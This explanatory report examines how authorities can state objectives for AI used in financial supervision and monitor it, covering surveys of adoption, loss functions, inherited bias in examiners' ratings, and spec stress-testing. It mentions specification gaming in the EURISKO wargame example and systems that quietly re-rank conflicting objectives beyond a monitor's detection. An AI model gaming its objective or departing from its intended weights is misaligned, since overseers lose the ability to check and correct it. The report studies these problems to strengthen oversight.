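# Specifying clear objectives for AI in financial supervision and monitoring its actions against them

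## Financial supervision, the AI it uses, and the question of objectives

Financial supervision means checking that banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies obey the law and stay sound enough to keep their promises to customers. The public bodies that do this are known as authorities, and they include central banks, securities commissions and specialised regulators such as the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). In the last few years, authorities have begun to use AI for some of this work, mostly for reading and summarising. A few systems now help choose which firms a supervisor should examine, and some authorities are looking at systems that would do more.

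A person who joins an authority learns its purpose from the statute, colleagues and common sense. An AI system has only what its designers tell it or train it to pursue. So it matters whether the authority can state its purpose precisely enough for the system to follow, and can check afterwards what the system did.

### A supervisor's year

Supervisors spend much of the year on paperwork. Typically every quarter, banks send them returns, which are standard forms that report the banks' capital, loans, bad debts and cash. Supervisors compare each return with the bank's last one and with those of similar banks, and ask about anything that looks odd. They also read many documents with no standard format, such as board minutes and the recovery plans in which large banks set out how they would restore their financial strength under severe stress. *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025), a survey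 for the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, a Basel institution that serves central banks), describes payments supervisors who receive long auditors' reports from many companies every year, some as scanned pages and some as slides.

Much of the remaining work is inspection. A team spends days or weeks at a firm, sampling loan files, interviewing managers and testing whether the firm's controls work in practice. Supervisors then rate the firm using the returns and the inspection findings. American bank examiners score each bank from 1 to 5, with 5 indicating the greatest concern, and watch banks with poor scores more closely. Where supervisors find a weakness, they require the firm to fix it, for example by raising more capital, improving a control or withdrawing a product. A firm that is slow to act, or that has broken the law, may face a fine, limits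 on its business or the loss of its licence.

No authority can do all this thoroughly for every firm. The FCA regulates the conduct of roughly 35,500 firms and, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up*, is preparing to supervise about 60,000 more businesses for anti-money-laundering compliance. Deciding where to look is therefore a large part of a supervisor's job.

Financial supervision is of three kinds, which in many countries are handled by different authorities. Conduct supervision concerns how firms treat customers and behave in markets. If a bank sold borrowers insurance they could never have claimed on, a conduct supervisor might order it to refund them. Microprudential supervision concerns the soundness of individual firms. If a bank has lent heavily against office buildings and set aside too little for losses, its supervisor can require it to hold more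 capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. Macroprudential policy concerns the stability of the financial system. When house prices and mortgage debt rise together across a country, an authority may limit how much all banks lend relative to borrowers' incomes, even if each bank looks healthy by itself.

### What authorities use AI for

Authorities were using machine learning, software that finds patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules, well before chatbots became popular. *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a BIS report to the G20 governments, describes several of these tools. The Central Bank of Brazil's ADAM identifies borrowers for whom banks have understated the likely losses, so that supervisors can demand larger provisions. The US Federal Reserve's LEX finds relevant passages across millions of files.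 The European Central Bank's Athena classifies documents, gauges their tone and flags emerging themes.

Generative AI, which produces text on request, came later and is used mostly for office work. Prenio surveyed 42 authorities between January and March 2025. Of these, 32 were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI for supervision, but only 12 were already using it. They used it mostly for basic document processing, including drafting inspection reports and letters, translating, and summarising news and filings, often with publicly available tools such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. Authorities were still building or testing more ambitious applications, such as chatbots that answer questions about the rulebook and programs that check a firm's documents against it. Only one authority had a generative tool that its staff needed to complete a supervisory process. At the others,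 using the tools was mostly optional. The respondents all belonged to a network for sharing experience of supervisory technology, so the figures probably overstate how widely authorities use generative AI.

A larger survey, covering all kinds of AI, gives a similar impression. For the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 130 authorities rated their own adoption of AI. Eight per cent chose "very limited", 40% were exploring, 33% were piloting, 18% were scaling up and 2% said that AI was transforming their work. About two in ten were therefore at an advanced stage, compared with four in ten of the financial firms in the same survey. In advanced economies, 31% of authorities were scaling up, compared with 9% in emerging and developing economies.

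The Cambridge figures by task matter more here than the overall level. Among authorities to which the task applied, 31% had deployed or were piloting AI for market surveillance and detecting misconduct, 24% for supervision and inspection processes, 17% for work on firms' solvency and liquidity, and 13% for macroprudential stress tests, which estimate how the whole system would fare in a bad scenario. Most of this was piloting, with full deployment at 9% for market surveillance and 5% for inspection. 63% of the authorities found it difficult to measure the value of the AI they had deployed, which suggests they may also struggle to tell whether a system is doing what they want.

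Other counts look very different. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* covers 35 institutions in the magazine's 2026 benchmark. All but 25.7% of them reported using AI, or 74.3% (the article rounds this up to "more than 75%"), compared with 24.2% a year earlier. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, in an industry report for S&P Global, cite a 2025 survey of 148 supervisors in which just 2% described sustained deployment of generative AI. These figures can all be right, because an authority where two analysts summarise filings with a chatbot counts as a user in the benchmark but not as a case of sustained deployment in the survey. With only 35 institutions in the benchmark, its one-year jump may also partly reflect which ones answered.

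The FCA has been unusually public about its plans. Its work programme for 2026/27 commits it to rolling out generative AI that reviews firms' documents, first tested in-house, across authorisations (the granting of licences) and supervision. In June 2026 its chief executive, Rathi (2026), said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that the FCA was "exploring agentic AI as our 'first responder'" to speed up its monitoring of wholesale markets, where it takes in a billion rows of data a day. Agentic AI means AI agents, which use tools to plan and carry out several steps with limited human direction. On 6 July the FCA published a review led by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. MLex's *UK finance regulator told to prepare for increasingly capable AI* (2026) counted seven recommendations to the board. One of them, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome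 of Mills Review on AI driven change* (2026), is to build and adopt an "AI-enabled agentic supervisory model". Because the review is advice to the board and Rathi spoke only of "exploring" agentic AI, it would be premature to say that the FCA has agents that supervise anyone.

### Informing, recommending and acting

Supervisory systems, meaning AI that an authority uses in its own supervisory work, include both a chatbot that finds the relevant paragraph of the rulebook and a program that orders a bank to raise capital. These uses require very different degrees of trust, so it helps to sort them by what happens to the output.

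Most current uses only give supervisors information. LEX finds passages, the rulebook chatbots find rules, and one authority in Prenio's survey is developing a tool that reads board minutes and reports how much each director dominates the discussion. The supervisor decides what the information means. The system still has some influence, because the supervisor may never read a passage it misses.

A smaller group of systems recommends actions to supervisors. The authority with the large volume of auditors' reports built a tool that extracts the text, summarises it by topic and grades how well each company complies with the rules. Supervisors use the grades to help choose which companies to examine next and which should face enforcement action. Fernández and colleagues interviewed officials at a central bank whose agent identifies high-risk categories at a supervised firm and suggests next steps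 to analysts. They report that a review that used to take a week now takes less than a day, and that the agent raises issues manual checks might miss. They do not say how often its suggestions were wrong.

Systems that act on firms are hard to find, and none of the surveys above reports one that imposes a remedy or penalty by itself. Fernández and colleagues describe agents in supervisory workflows as limited mainly to the role of reviewer, guiding inspectors in real time. Their closest example of action is the virtual assistants that the central banks of Portugal and Mozambique offer to answer the public's questions about banking products.

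Engineers use three terms for the human's role in such arrangements. If a system that flags weak banks for inspection has a human *in* the loop, a supervisor must approve each flag before it leads to an inspection. With a human *on* the loop, the system books inspections itself while a supervisor watches and can cancel them. With a human *out* of the loop, the system books them and nobody reviews its choices before they take effect. The BIS draws a similar line between "copilots", which leave staff directly in charge of the process, and agents, which staff oversee. The FCA places its new authorisation tool on the copilot side, promising that its people will remain "at the heart of decision-making".

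How long authorities will want to stay there is open to dispute. Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic's Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) presented the Cambridge report as a call for regulators to adopt agents that can take actions without human oversight, to match the systems in the firms they supervise. Yet in the same Cambridge report a World Bank team describes a consensus among authorities in emerging and developing economies that supervisors must keep the final say over AI-assisted decisions and be able to explain them. (Whether a supervisor who approves flags all day really examines them is another matter.)

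### Six criteria for handing a task to AI

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), economists at the London School of Economics and the Bank of Canada, propose six criteria for judging which tasks an authority could safely hand over to AI. Their paper, *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, was revised in 2024.

- Data: does the system have enough to learn from, or do things outside any training dataset affect the decision? Systemic crises are the hard case, since by the figures they cite a typical OECD country suffers one only one year in 43.
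- Mutability: do the rules stay fixed, or does the authority rewrite them in response to events?
- Objectives: can AI have clear objectives, and can anyone monitor its actions in light of them?
- Authority: could one official take the decision, or does it need a committee, or many bodies acting together?
- Responsibility: does the use of AI by private firms make it harder to detect misbehaviour and to hold a human responsible for the damage?
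- Consequences: are mistakes small, large but manageable, or catastrophic?

Danielsson and Uthemann then grade seven groups of tasks on each criterion. They rate the objectives as "clear" for fraud, compliance and consumer protection, and for resolving a small bank's failure, which means winding the bank up or selling it in an orderly way. Objectives are "mostly clear" for microprudential risk management, routine forecasting, and work against crime and terrorism. They are "complex" for attacks by nation states, the failure of a large bank and severe market turmoil, and "complex and conflicting" for global systemic crises.

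Danielsson and Uthemann place microprudential regulation at the easy end of the scale because the rulebook is known and hardly changes over the time in which a supervisor makes a decision. When the rules do change, an AI system can take in the new ones and observe how human supervisors apply them. Danielsson and Uthemann include consumer protection and fraud in microprudential regulation, whereas many authorities would treat conduct as a third branch of supervision. Macroprudential regulation is at the hard end because, they argue, an authority can define its objective only in very abstract terms and may not know what it wants in a particular crisis until the crisis has begun.

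The grades are the considered judgement of the two economists, who describe no scoring method, panel of raters or test of a system on any of the tasks, so "mostly clear" should carry no more weight than an informed opinion. They also judge the rules fully changeable for exactly the tasks whose objectives they call complex. This agreement between the columns is weaker evidence than it looks. Unstable rules may make objectives unclear, but the two columns may also largely record the same impression twice.

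Some routine work also fits the scheme less well than one might expect, because nobody has managed to write down its objective. Licensing has no row of its own, but it is everyday supervision, done under a rulebook and outside any crisis. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance points out that once an applicant has met the numerical minimums, such as minimum capital, the remaining criteria are usually qualitative and cover the owners, governance, business plan and internal controls. It may therefore be hard to find objective measures from which a system could learn when to favour an application.

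The third criterion also covers two questions, how clear the objective is and whether anyone could monitor a system's actions against it. The grades in the table cover only the first, because "clear" and "complex" describe the objective itself. Compliance with a perfectly clear objective may be very hard to observe.

### From mandate to specification

The system that flags weak banks shows where the two questions come apart, and it needs a few terms.

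The *mandate* is what the law requires the authority to achieve, together with the limits on its powers. Suppose a statute requires the authority to promote the safety and soundness of banks without burdening them more than is necessary for that purpose. Software can't run on that sentence alone, so the designers have to choose an *objective*, which is what they tell or train the system to achieve. Here the objective might be to identify banks weak enough to need an inspection.

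No one can directly observe whether a bank is weak, however, because a weak bank can survive for years by luck. So the designers choose a *measure*, an observable quantity that stands in for the objective. They might train the system to predict which banks will fail within two years, because failures are on record. But failures are few, so they might instead train it to predict the ratings that examiners gave in the past, which are plentiful. A system trained on those ratings imitates the examiners, including whatever they tend to overlook.

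The *specification* is the full statement of the system's objectives, their order or weights, and its constraints. A *weight* sets how much one objective counts relative to another when the system cannot meet both. A *constraint* is a limit the system may not cross, whatever the gain. One example is a ban on using data that the authority may lawfully use only for another purpose.

The weights can determine which version of a system is better. Imagine an authority that supervises 500 banks, ten of which will fail within two years, and has staff for at most 50 inspections. Version A of its system flags 50 banks and catches eight of the ten. It leaves two *missed cases*, banks that fail without having been flagged, and raises 42 *false alarms*, sound banks that it flagged. Version B flags only 20 banks and catches six, which leaves four missed cases and 14 false alarms. If one missed case counts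 as much as *w* false alarms, the total harm, measured in false alarms, is 2*w* + 42 for version A and 4*w* + 14 for version B. Version A is better when *w* is above 14, and version B when it is below. The statute in the example supports both finding weak banks and sparing sound ones but does not set *w*, so somebody at the authority, or at the company that sold it the software, will have chosen a value, perhaps without noticing.

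Banks already see false alarms on this scale. The BIS reports that in banks' own rule-based monitoring for money laundering, it is not uncommon for 95% or more of alerts to be false.

The *monitor* is the person, program or body that compares the system's actions with its specification. Suppose the system flags 50 banks, supervisors inspect them all and demand remedies, and two years later all 50 are still in business. The monitor cannot tell from the record of bank failures whether the flags were false alarms or the banks were weak and the inspections saved them.

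An authority that wants to use such a system therefore needs to know whether it can state the objective, with its weights and limits, so that the system pursues the law's purpose. It also needs to know whether anyone can tell from the system's actions if it followed that objective.

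## How a legal mandate becomes an instruction a system can follow

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the UK's banks, insurers and major investment firms, and Parliament has charged it with promoting their safety and soundness. If the PRA wanted a system to flag weak banks, this duty would pass through at least four versions: the statute, the PRA's policy, an operational test that gives an answer for any particular bank, and the objective as developers give it to the system. Different people write each version, and some of the meaning is usually lost between one version and the next.

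### From the statute to the system

Section 2B of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires the PRA to advance safety and soundness "so far as is reasonably possible". The PRA must do this mainly by seeking to keep firms' business from harming the stability of the UK financial system, and to minimise the harm that a firm's failure could cause. Another clause protects the continuity of core services at ring-fenced banks, which the law separates from riskier investment banking. Parliament has therefore decided that soundness matters chiefly because unsound firms harm others. It has also accepted that some firms will fail, since it requires the PRA to minimise the harm from failure, but it has not decided how much harm is tolerable.

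Parliament also ranked the PRA's objectives. The PRA has two primary objectives and two secondary ones, according to the foreword to its approach document (PRA, 2023). The other primary objective, which applies only to insurers, is to help secure appropriate protection for policyholders. The secondary objectives are to facilitate effective competition and, since 2023, the international competitiveness and growth of the UK economy. An earlier wording of the competition duty, reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation, requires the PRA to pursue competition while acting in a way that advances its main objectives. Competition can thus help the PRA choose between two ways of making banks safer, but it can't justify a step that doesn't make them safer.

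This ranking still leaves some choices unresolved. If capital requirements of 10%, 11% and 12% would all make banks safer than they are today, and the lowest would let more new banks into the market, it is unclear whether the priority of safety demands 12% or whether the PRA may choose 10%. Supervisors can debate this in committee when the case arises, but a program needs an answer in advance. The ranking also differs between authorities. Under the *Financial Services Act 2012*, promoting effective competition in the interests of consumers is an FCA objective in its own right, so a system shared by the two authorities would need two specifications.

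PRA officials write the policy version. The body of the approach document follows the statute closely, but the foreword shortens the general objective to a single clause that does not mention ring-fenced banks. Officials must also settle matters that Parliament left open, such as how much more attention a large bank deserves than a small one.

Risk specialists usually write the operational test. They might ask whether the bank's capital will fall below its required minimum within 12 months. This is clear and can eventually be checked against the bank's returns. But the specialists have chosen to measure capital rather than cash, and a bank with enough capital on paper can fail in days if its depositors leave. They have also dropped the statute's concern with harm to others. Suppose a small bank has a 20% chance of failing the test and its collapse would cost the rest of the system £10 million,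 while a large bank has a 2% chance and its collapse would cost £5 billion. The test would rank the small bank first, even though, if failing the test meant collapse, the expected harm would be £2 million for the small bank and £100 million for the large one.

Developers at the authority or a software supplier write the final version of the instruction, and they may never have read section 2B. They make decisions that look technical, such as which years of data to use and how to treat a bank that has no failure on its record because a rival bought it a week before it would have failed.

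### Writing the objective as a formula

One of the most exact ways to give an AI system its objective is a loss function, a formula that converts the system's mistakes into a number. Training adjusts the system to make that number as small as possible. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that training algorithms need such a function to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of alternative actions, including how the financial system will react to them.

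In the simplest case, the loss is the total harm from the earlier example, false alarms plus *w* times missed cases. Suppose a bank has a probability *p* of failing. On average, leaving it unflagged adds *pw* to the loss and flagging it adds 1 − *p*. The system therefore minimizes the loss by flagging every bank for which *pw* > 1 − *p*, or equivalently *p* > 1/(1 + *w*). If a missed case counts as much as 14 false alarms, the system should flag any bank with more than a one-in-15 chance of failure.

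The great advantage of this form is that the designers have to write down *w*, so a board member or a court can read the number and object to it. (How an authority should choose such weights is a separate problem.) The system treats anything the formula leaves out as worth nothing, and those omissions stay hidden. The formula also counts every failure equally, so it repeats the operational test's mistake about large and small banks. The designers could multiply each missed case by the harm the failure would do, but somebody would then have to estimate in pounds the harm from the collapse of a bank that is still open. Danielsson and Uthemann ask what higher-level objectives a given loss function induces. That question is useful to any authority that buys a system, because the supplier can show it a formula and leave it to work out the policy.

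### Learning the objective from past decisions

Designers who can't define a weak bank with a formula can train the system to predict past supervisory decisions, such as examiners' ratings, from banks' regulatory returns. Danielsson and Uthemann list past compliance and supervisory decisions among the data authorities already hold. The designers must specify which decisions the system should copy, but nobody has to state what standard the supervisors applied or whether they all applied the same one.

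In the United States, they did not. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) compared examiners by studying state-chartered banks, many of which have two supervisors, a state agency and a federal one, that take turns examining them. Because a fixed rotation, not the bank's condition, determines which agency comes next, a consistent difference between the agencies' ratings of the same bank must come largely from the agencies. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, examinations take place every 12 or 18 months, and the study covered banks with assets below $10 billion and CAMELS ratings (the 1-to-5 scores described earlier) of 3 or better from 1996 to 2010. Amit Seru, one of the researchers, told the newspaper that the results also held when they added banks rated 4 and 5.

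The 2014 version of *Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors. State supervisors then partly offset these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower returns on assets under federal supervisors.

What later happened to a bank helps show whether a tough rating was accurate. Agarwal and colleagues found more bank failures in states with more lenient supervision, and in the 2013 version they report that a state agency's leniency towards a particular bank predicted severe distress at that bank later. This suggests that the state ratings were often too generous. However, the sample includes the financial crisis, when leniency was unusually likely to end badly.

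In their 2012 draft, the researchers thought that influence from the banking industry and the characteristics of supervisory staff could explain some of the difference. In the 2013 draft, they pointed instead to how much each agency cared about the local economy and to its staff and money. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient with banks that might later hire them.

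A system trained on these ratings would inherit the inconsistency. Suppose that, for banks in a given condition, state examiners downgrade 5% and federal examiners 10%. If the training data contain equal numbers of state and federal examinations, the system learns to expect a downgrade in 7.5% of cases, a standard that neither agency applied. If the data record which agency did each examination, the system can learn both standards, and the designers must choose between them. If the data include each bank's home state, the system may learn to rate banks more leniently in states where examiners are lenient, which are the states where more banks failed.

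The usual check would not reveal the problem either. Developers test such a system on ratings they kept out of the training data, but those ratings contain the same leniency, so the system would score well. Examiners also influence the system's inputs, because a bank's reported bad loans depend partly on who examined it.

### Writing rules as code

Some authorities want to translate their rules directly into code. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest turning the rulebook into a "logic engine" that could reveal contradictions and gaps in the rules and then help enforce them, and they report that several authorities have made progress. In 2018, the FCA and the Bank of England began a similar pilot with a group of banks, called Digital Regulatory Reporting. It covered the rules on what firms must report, a sensible place to start because much reporting consists of adding up defined items.

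Anyone who writes a legal rule as code must define every term, every exception and the order in which the exceptions apply. This is easy for a rule that caps any loan to one borrower at a set share of a bank's capital, although someone must still decide whether two companies with the same owner count as one borrower. It is much harder for a broad legal standard. A new American rule shows which parts of such a standard are difficult to express in code.

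US law lets bank regulators respond to an "unsafe or unsound practice" with measures ranging from orders to stop and fines to the loss of deposit insurance, but the statute does not define the phrase. For decades some courts relied on a description that John Horne, then chairman of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, gave Congress in 1966. He described it as conduct contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk, loss or damage.

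In October 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed a narrower definition of "unsafe or unsound practices". They adopted the final rule on 27 August 2026 and published it in the Federal Register (2026) on 1 September. It takes effect on 2 November. The Federal Reserve did not join them but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

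In logical form, the new definition is short:

unsafe or unsound = imprudent AND (likely material harm OR likely material risk to the insurance fund OR past material harm)

"Harm" here means harm to the bank's financial condition, and the insurance fund repays depositors when a bank fails. A "matter requiring attention", a formal finding of a problem that the bank must correct, has a lower bar. It requires either an actual violation of banking law or imprudent conduct that "could reasonably be expected" to do the same kinds of harm or has already done material harm. A logic engine could help by confirming, for instance, that every unsafe practice also qualifies as a matter requiring attention, provided that anything likely can also reasonably be expected.

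But a program can apply the definition only after someone has told it whether each condition is true, and the agencies declined to define the conditions exactly. They refused commenters' request for a list of generally accepted standards of prudent operation. They invited views on a minimum probability for "likely", such as 10% or 51%, but set none. They also set no time horizon and no threshold for "material" harm, leaving these matters to examiners' judgement based on "objective facts and sound reasoning". They require examiners to treat a given harm as material sooner at a riskier bank, but do not specify how much sooner.

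They also declined to list the "banking or banking-related" laws whose violation counts. By their account, a tax regulation that requires a bank to send forms to its depositors is banking-related, but one that requires it to send forms to its employees is not. The easiest part to code is the list of what harm can affect: capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

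The agencies refused to give numbers because, they argued, the figures would rest on subjective assumptions and give a false sense of precision. That is a fair point for human examiners, but a system that estimates probabilities needs a cut-off before it can classify harm as "likely". Whoever sets that cut-off at 30% or 50%, probably in a configuration file, will be making the decision that the agencies thought nobody could credibly make.

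Narrowing a standard also changes what a system should look for. Opponents of the rule objected that it is often too late to prevent harm once it is likely, and that the rule would miss unlikely but severe harms. The agencies answer that the bar for matters requiring attention is lower. They believe it would have let examiners act in 2022 on the exposure to rising interest rates at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. This judgement is made in hindsight, and the OCC acknowledges that the narrower standard could delay examiners in identifying risks, though it thinks this unlikely. The OCC also expects to issue fewer findings and to save banks more than $100 million.

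The agencies also excluded risk to the wider financial system from the rule, whereas the PRA's statute makes that risk central to safety and soundness. An AI system built to the American definition would therefore pursue the wrong objective for the PRA, even though both mandates use nearly the same words.

The proposal also erred in applying the same definition to individual bankers, which the agencies corrected before adopting it. One person's misconduct rarely does material harm to a very large bank, so a loan officer who approved reckless loans there could have escaped any penalty, moved to a small bank and done it again. The agencies found this flaw because they published the text for comment and received 36 responses. Designers who write an objective straight into code rarely get such a review.

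A system trained on earlier years' findings will keep applying the broader standard after 2 November unless somebody retrains it or changes the labels. CAMELS ratings may also change, since the council that coordinates US bank examinations proposed revisions in May 2026.

### Written instructions and the gaps in them

Language models can take their objective in ordinary prose. An authority could give one the statute, the policy, the definition above and some worked examples, and ask whether a bank's conduct is unsafe or unsound. An objective in this form takes less work to write than in any other. A conventional program could not apply "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" until somebody defined the phrase, but a language model will produce an answer anyway. The authority cannot see how the model interpreted the phrase or what it did when two instructions conflicted.

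Even careful drafting would leave some of these gaps. Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what should happen in every situation. Practically all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee every situation or write down what to do in each. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares the objectives people give AI systems to such contracts. A worker paid by the number of boxes she carries across a room will walk around a vase in her way, although her contract does not mention vases. She knows that her employer would not want it broken and that the law would probably hold her responsible if she broke it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

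Danielsson and Uthemann describe a real case from the 1980s in which a program called EURISKO beat all its human opponents in a naval wargame by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre. Nobody has to tell a human admiral not to do that. The organisers changed the rules after each of the program's three victories, and eventually told its creator, Douglas Lenat, that he and EURISKO were no longer welcome.

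When people apply a legal mandate, courts and shared norms fill the gaps. "Unsafe or unsound" worked as a legal standard for decades without a definition because examiners learned from colleagues what it meant and judges corrected the agencies when they stretched it. In 1981, a federal appeals court refused to let the Home Loan Bank Board base its intervention on a possible loss of public confidence in a savings association, because that would have led to "open-ended supervision". The court made this correction after the Board had acted, and could make it because the association had been able to challenge the Board.

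How a supervisory system fills gaps in its objective depends on the objective's form. A loss function gives zero weight to anything it omits. A system trained on labels picks up the habits of past examiners, including their leniency. Code applies the programmer's default to any case that matches no rule. A language model comes closest to the worker with the boxes, because it has usually learned from an enormous amount of human writing that one does not break vases. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that AI may need a broad education of this kind if nobody can specify its objectives fully in advance. But that education also includes training by the company that built the model to follow the company's own rules, which no authority chose.

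### Testing a specification by looking for disagreement

Before using a written specification, an authority can look for some of these gaps by giving the same difficult cases to several models and studying the cases where their answers differ. If the text settles a case, models that follow it should give similar answers. Widely different answers suggest that the text leaves the decision to the models.

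Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, using the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They then had AI models write requests in which the two values conflict, such as a demand for a punchy board presentation promising that a move to cloud computing will "definitely" halve IT costs. They also wrote versions in which the user strongly favours one value. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, and they analysed a varied subset of about 300,000.

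Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each scenario. Another model scored every answer from 0, strongly opposed to a value, to 6, strongly in favour of it. Zhang and colleagues then calculated the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of spread, for each of the two values. They used the larger figure and treated 1.5 or more as high disagreement. For example, scores of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3 from five models have a standard deviation of about 0.5, while scores of 1, 1, 2, 5 and 6 have one of about 2.1. More than 220,000 scenarios produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and more than 70,000 divided most of the models. These counts are weak evidence of how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers built the scenarios to force a conflict.

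Disagreement between companies' models could reflect the companies' different rules, so the more informative test used five OpenAI models and the one specification that OpenAI had published for them. Three models acted as judges and voted on whether each answer complied. One judge, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the five models under test, so it judged its own answers too. The judges faulted all five answers in 1.1% of a random sample of scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios where the five models disagreed strongly. The rate rose from 0.7% in the scenarios with the least disagreement to 9.7% in those with the most. When no answer complies, the specification itself may be at fault, and Zhang and colleagues found examples of this in the cases they read. In some, one principle required the models to assume good intentions while another required them to avoid potential harm, so either helping or refusing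 broke a rule. In others, a phrase such as "objective point of view" had no agreed meaning for the question at hand. Some of the disagreement will also have come from differences in the models' size and training.

The judges disagreed too. Over 5,000 answers, one judge found fault with 48.1% and the others with 35.5% and 36.5%. Any two of them agreed between 68% and 77% of the time. Their overall agreement on a scale called Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.42. One dispute concerned an answer that explained bank loan underwriting with a simplified example. One judge accepted it because it was educational and disclosed no bank's actual method, while another called it financial advice without the necessary disclaimer. Zhang and colleagues put most such disputes down to different readings of the specification, not to carelessness, and suggest using them to find the passages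 that need a definition or another example. (The same weakness matters again when an authority uses a model to check a system in operation.)

The test could easily be adapted to supervision. An authority could write 200 short case files about invented banks, give them to several models with its draft instructions, and ask each model whether the conduct warrants a formal finding. One file might describe a bank running old software that is no longer updated. In the preamble to the American rule, the agencies say that such a weakness can sometimes qualify as unsafe or unsound, depending on how severe and likely the harm is and on the bank's other safeguards. If the models split evenly, policy staff can decide which answer they want, add the case to the instructions and run the test again. They would also learn how much the answers depend on the model supplier. Zhang and colleagues found that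 where specifications were ambiguous, Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok favoured efficiency. An authority that changed model supplier might therefore change its supervisory policy even if its instructions stayed the same.

Agreement among models is weaker evidence about a specification than disagreement is. When a user asked for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, all the OpenAI models refused, although the researchers read the specification as requiring them to write it. In another case, the judges passed all the models' answers, even though some were much more useful than others, because the specification did not distinguish a bare refusal from a helpful one. An authority would need experienced examiners to check a sample of the cases on which every model agrees. The examiners would need to work separately at first,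 because those from different agencies may disagree.

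## Why several objectives make departures hard to detect

An authority can define every term in a specification without saying how much each objective counts against the others. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that an AI system with conflicting objectives may rank them in an order its operators would not have chosen, particularly in circumstances its training data did not cover. If nobody has written down the right order, the monitor may not be able to detect this.

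### Two thresholds for 1,000 banks

Imagine an authority that supervises 1,000 banks, 20 of which will fail within two years. The specification for its system lists two objectives, to find weak banks and to avoid burdening sound ones. The system gives each bank a risk score and flags those above a threshold. With a strict threshold, it catches 15 of the 20 failing banks and raises 147 false alarms. With a loose threshold, it catches 19 but raises 392 false alarms.

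Suppose a software update from the supplier moves the system from the strict threshold to the loose one, so that supervisors have 411 banks to inspect instead of 162. The authority's internal auditor, acting as monitor, has to decide whether the system has departed from its specification. The supplier tells her that it now catches four more failures, and the head of inspections tells her that it flags 245 more sound banks. Both are right, and the specification does not settle whether the change is a departure.

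The auditor needs to know how many false alarms one missed case is worth. This is the weight *w* of the earlier examples, here called *c*. The total harm is 5*c* + 147 with the strict threshold and *c* + 392 with the loose one. These are equal when *c* = 61.25. The strict threshold is better below that value and the loose one above it. If the authority hasn't stated a value, the auditor can't fault either threshold.

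A rough value may be enough to identify a departure. If the authority has said that a missed case is worth between 20 and 50 false alarms, the strict threshold is better throughout that range, and the auditor can report the change as a departure. A range of 50 to 100 includes the point where the two thresholds are equally good, so either could be the better choice.

### The argument in general

The same difficulty arises whenever a system has several objectives and no stated weights:

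1. Each action open to the system leads to a result on every objective. In the example, a result is a pair of numbers, missed cases and false alarms, and lower is better for both.
2. One result *dominates* another if it is better on at least one objective and worse on none. The results that no other result dominates form the *frontier*. From there, the system can do better on one objective only by doing worse on another.
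3. Suppose the frontier is convex, which here means that it bulges towards the ideal of no missed cases and no false alarms. Then for any point on it, one can draw a straight line through that point with no attainable result on the ideal side. The slope of the line is a rate of exchange between the two errors, and at that rate no attainable result beats the chosen one.
4. Every result on the frontier is therefore best for some set of weights. A monitor who sees only results and does not know the weights can't rule out the set that would justify what the system did. She can fault only a dominated action, one that did worse on some objective and no better on any other.

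If the system had missed five banks and raised 180 false alarms, for example, the auditor could object whatever the value of *c*, because the strict threshold would have missed no more banks and raised fewer false alarms. But she would have to know that the strict threshold was available. In practice, a monitor sees what the system did but has to find out what else it could have done, perhaps by running a rival system on the same data.

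Extra objectives make it harder for the monitor to fault the system's choices. Suppose a system can choose among 100 actions whose scores on each objective are random and unrelated. With one objective, the monitor can fault 99 of them because another action scores higher. With several objectives, she can't fault an action unless another scores higher on all of them. On average, she can't fault about five actions with two objectives, 14 with three, and 28 with four. These numbers are even higher if the objectives conflict, as finding weak banks and sparing sound ones do, because an action that does well on one objective tends to do badly on another.

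The argument is weaker if the frontier is not convex. Suppose the system has one more threshold available, which misses three banks and raises 300 false alarms. Neither of the other two thresholds dominates it. But it beats the strict threshold only if *c* is above 76.5, and the loose one only if *c* is below 46, so it is not the best choice for any fixed *c*. The auditor could therefore fault the choice of this threshold without knowing *c*, provided that the authority trades one error for the other at a constant rate. An authority that instead wanted at most three missed cases and at most 300 false alarms would choose this threshold without being inconsistent.

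### The weights in early-warning models

Economists have dealt with this problem for years in early-warning models, which estimate whether a bank or a whole financial system is heading for trouble. To be useful to a policymaker, such a model needs a rule for when to issue a warning.

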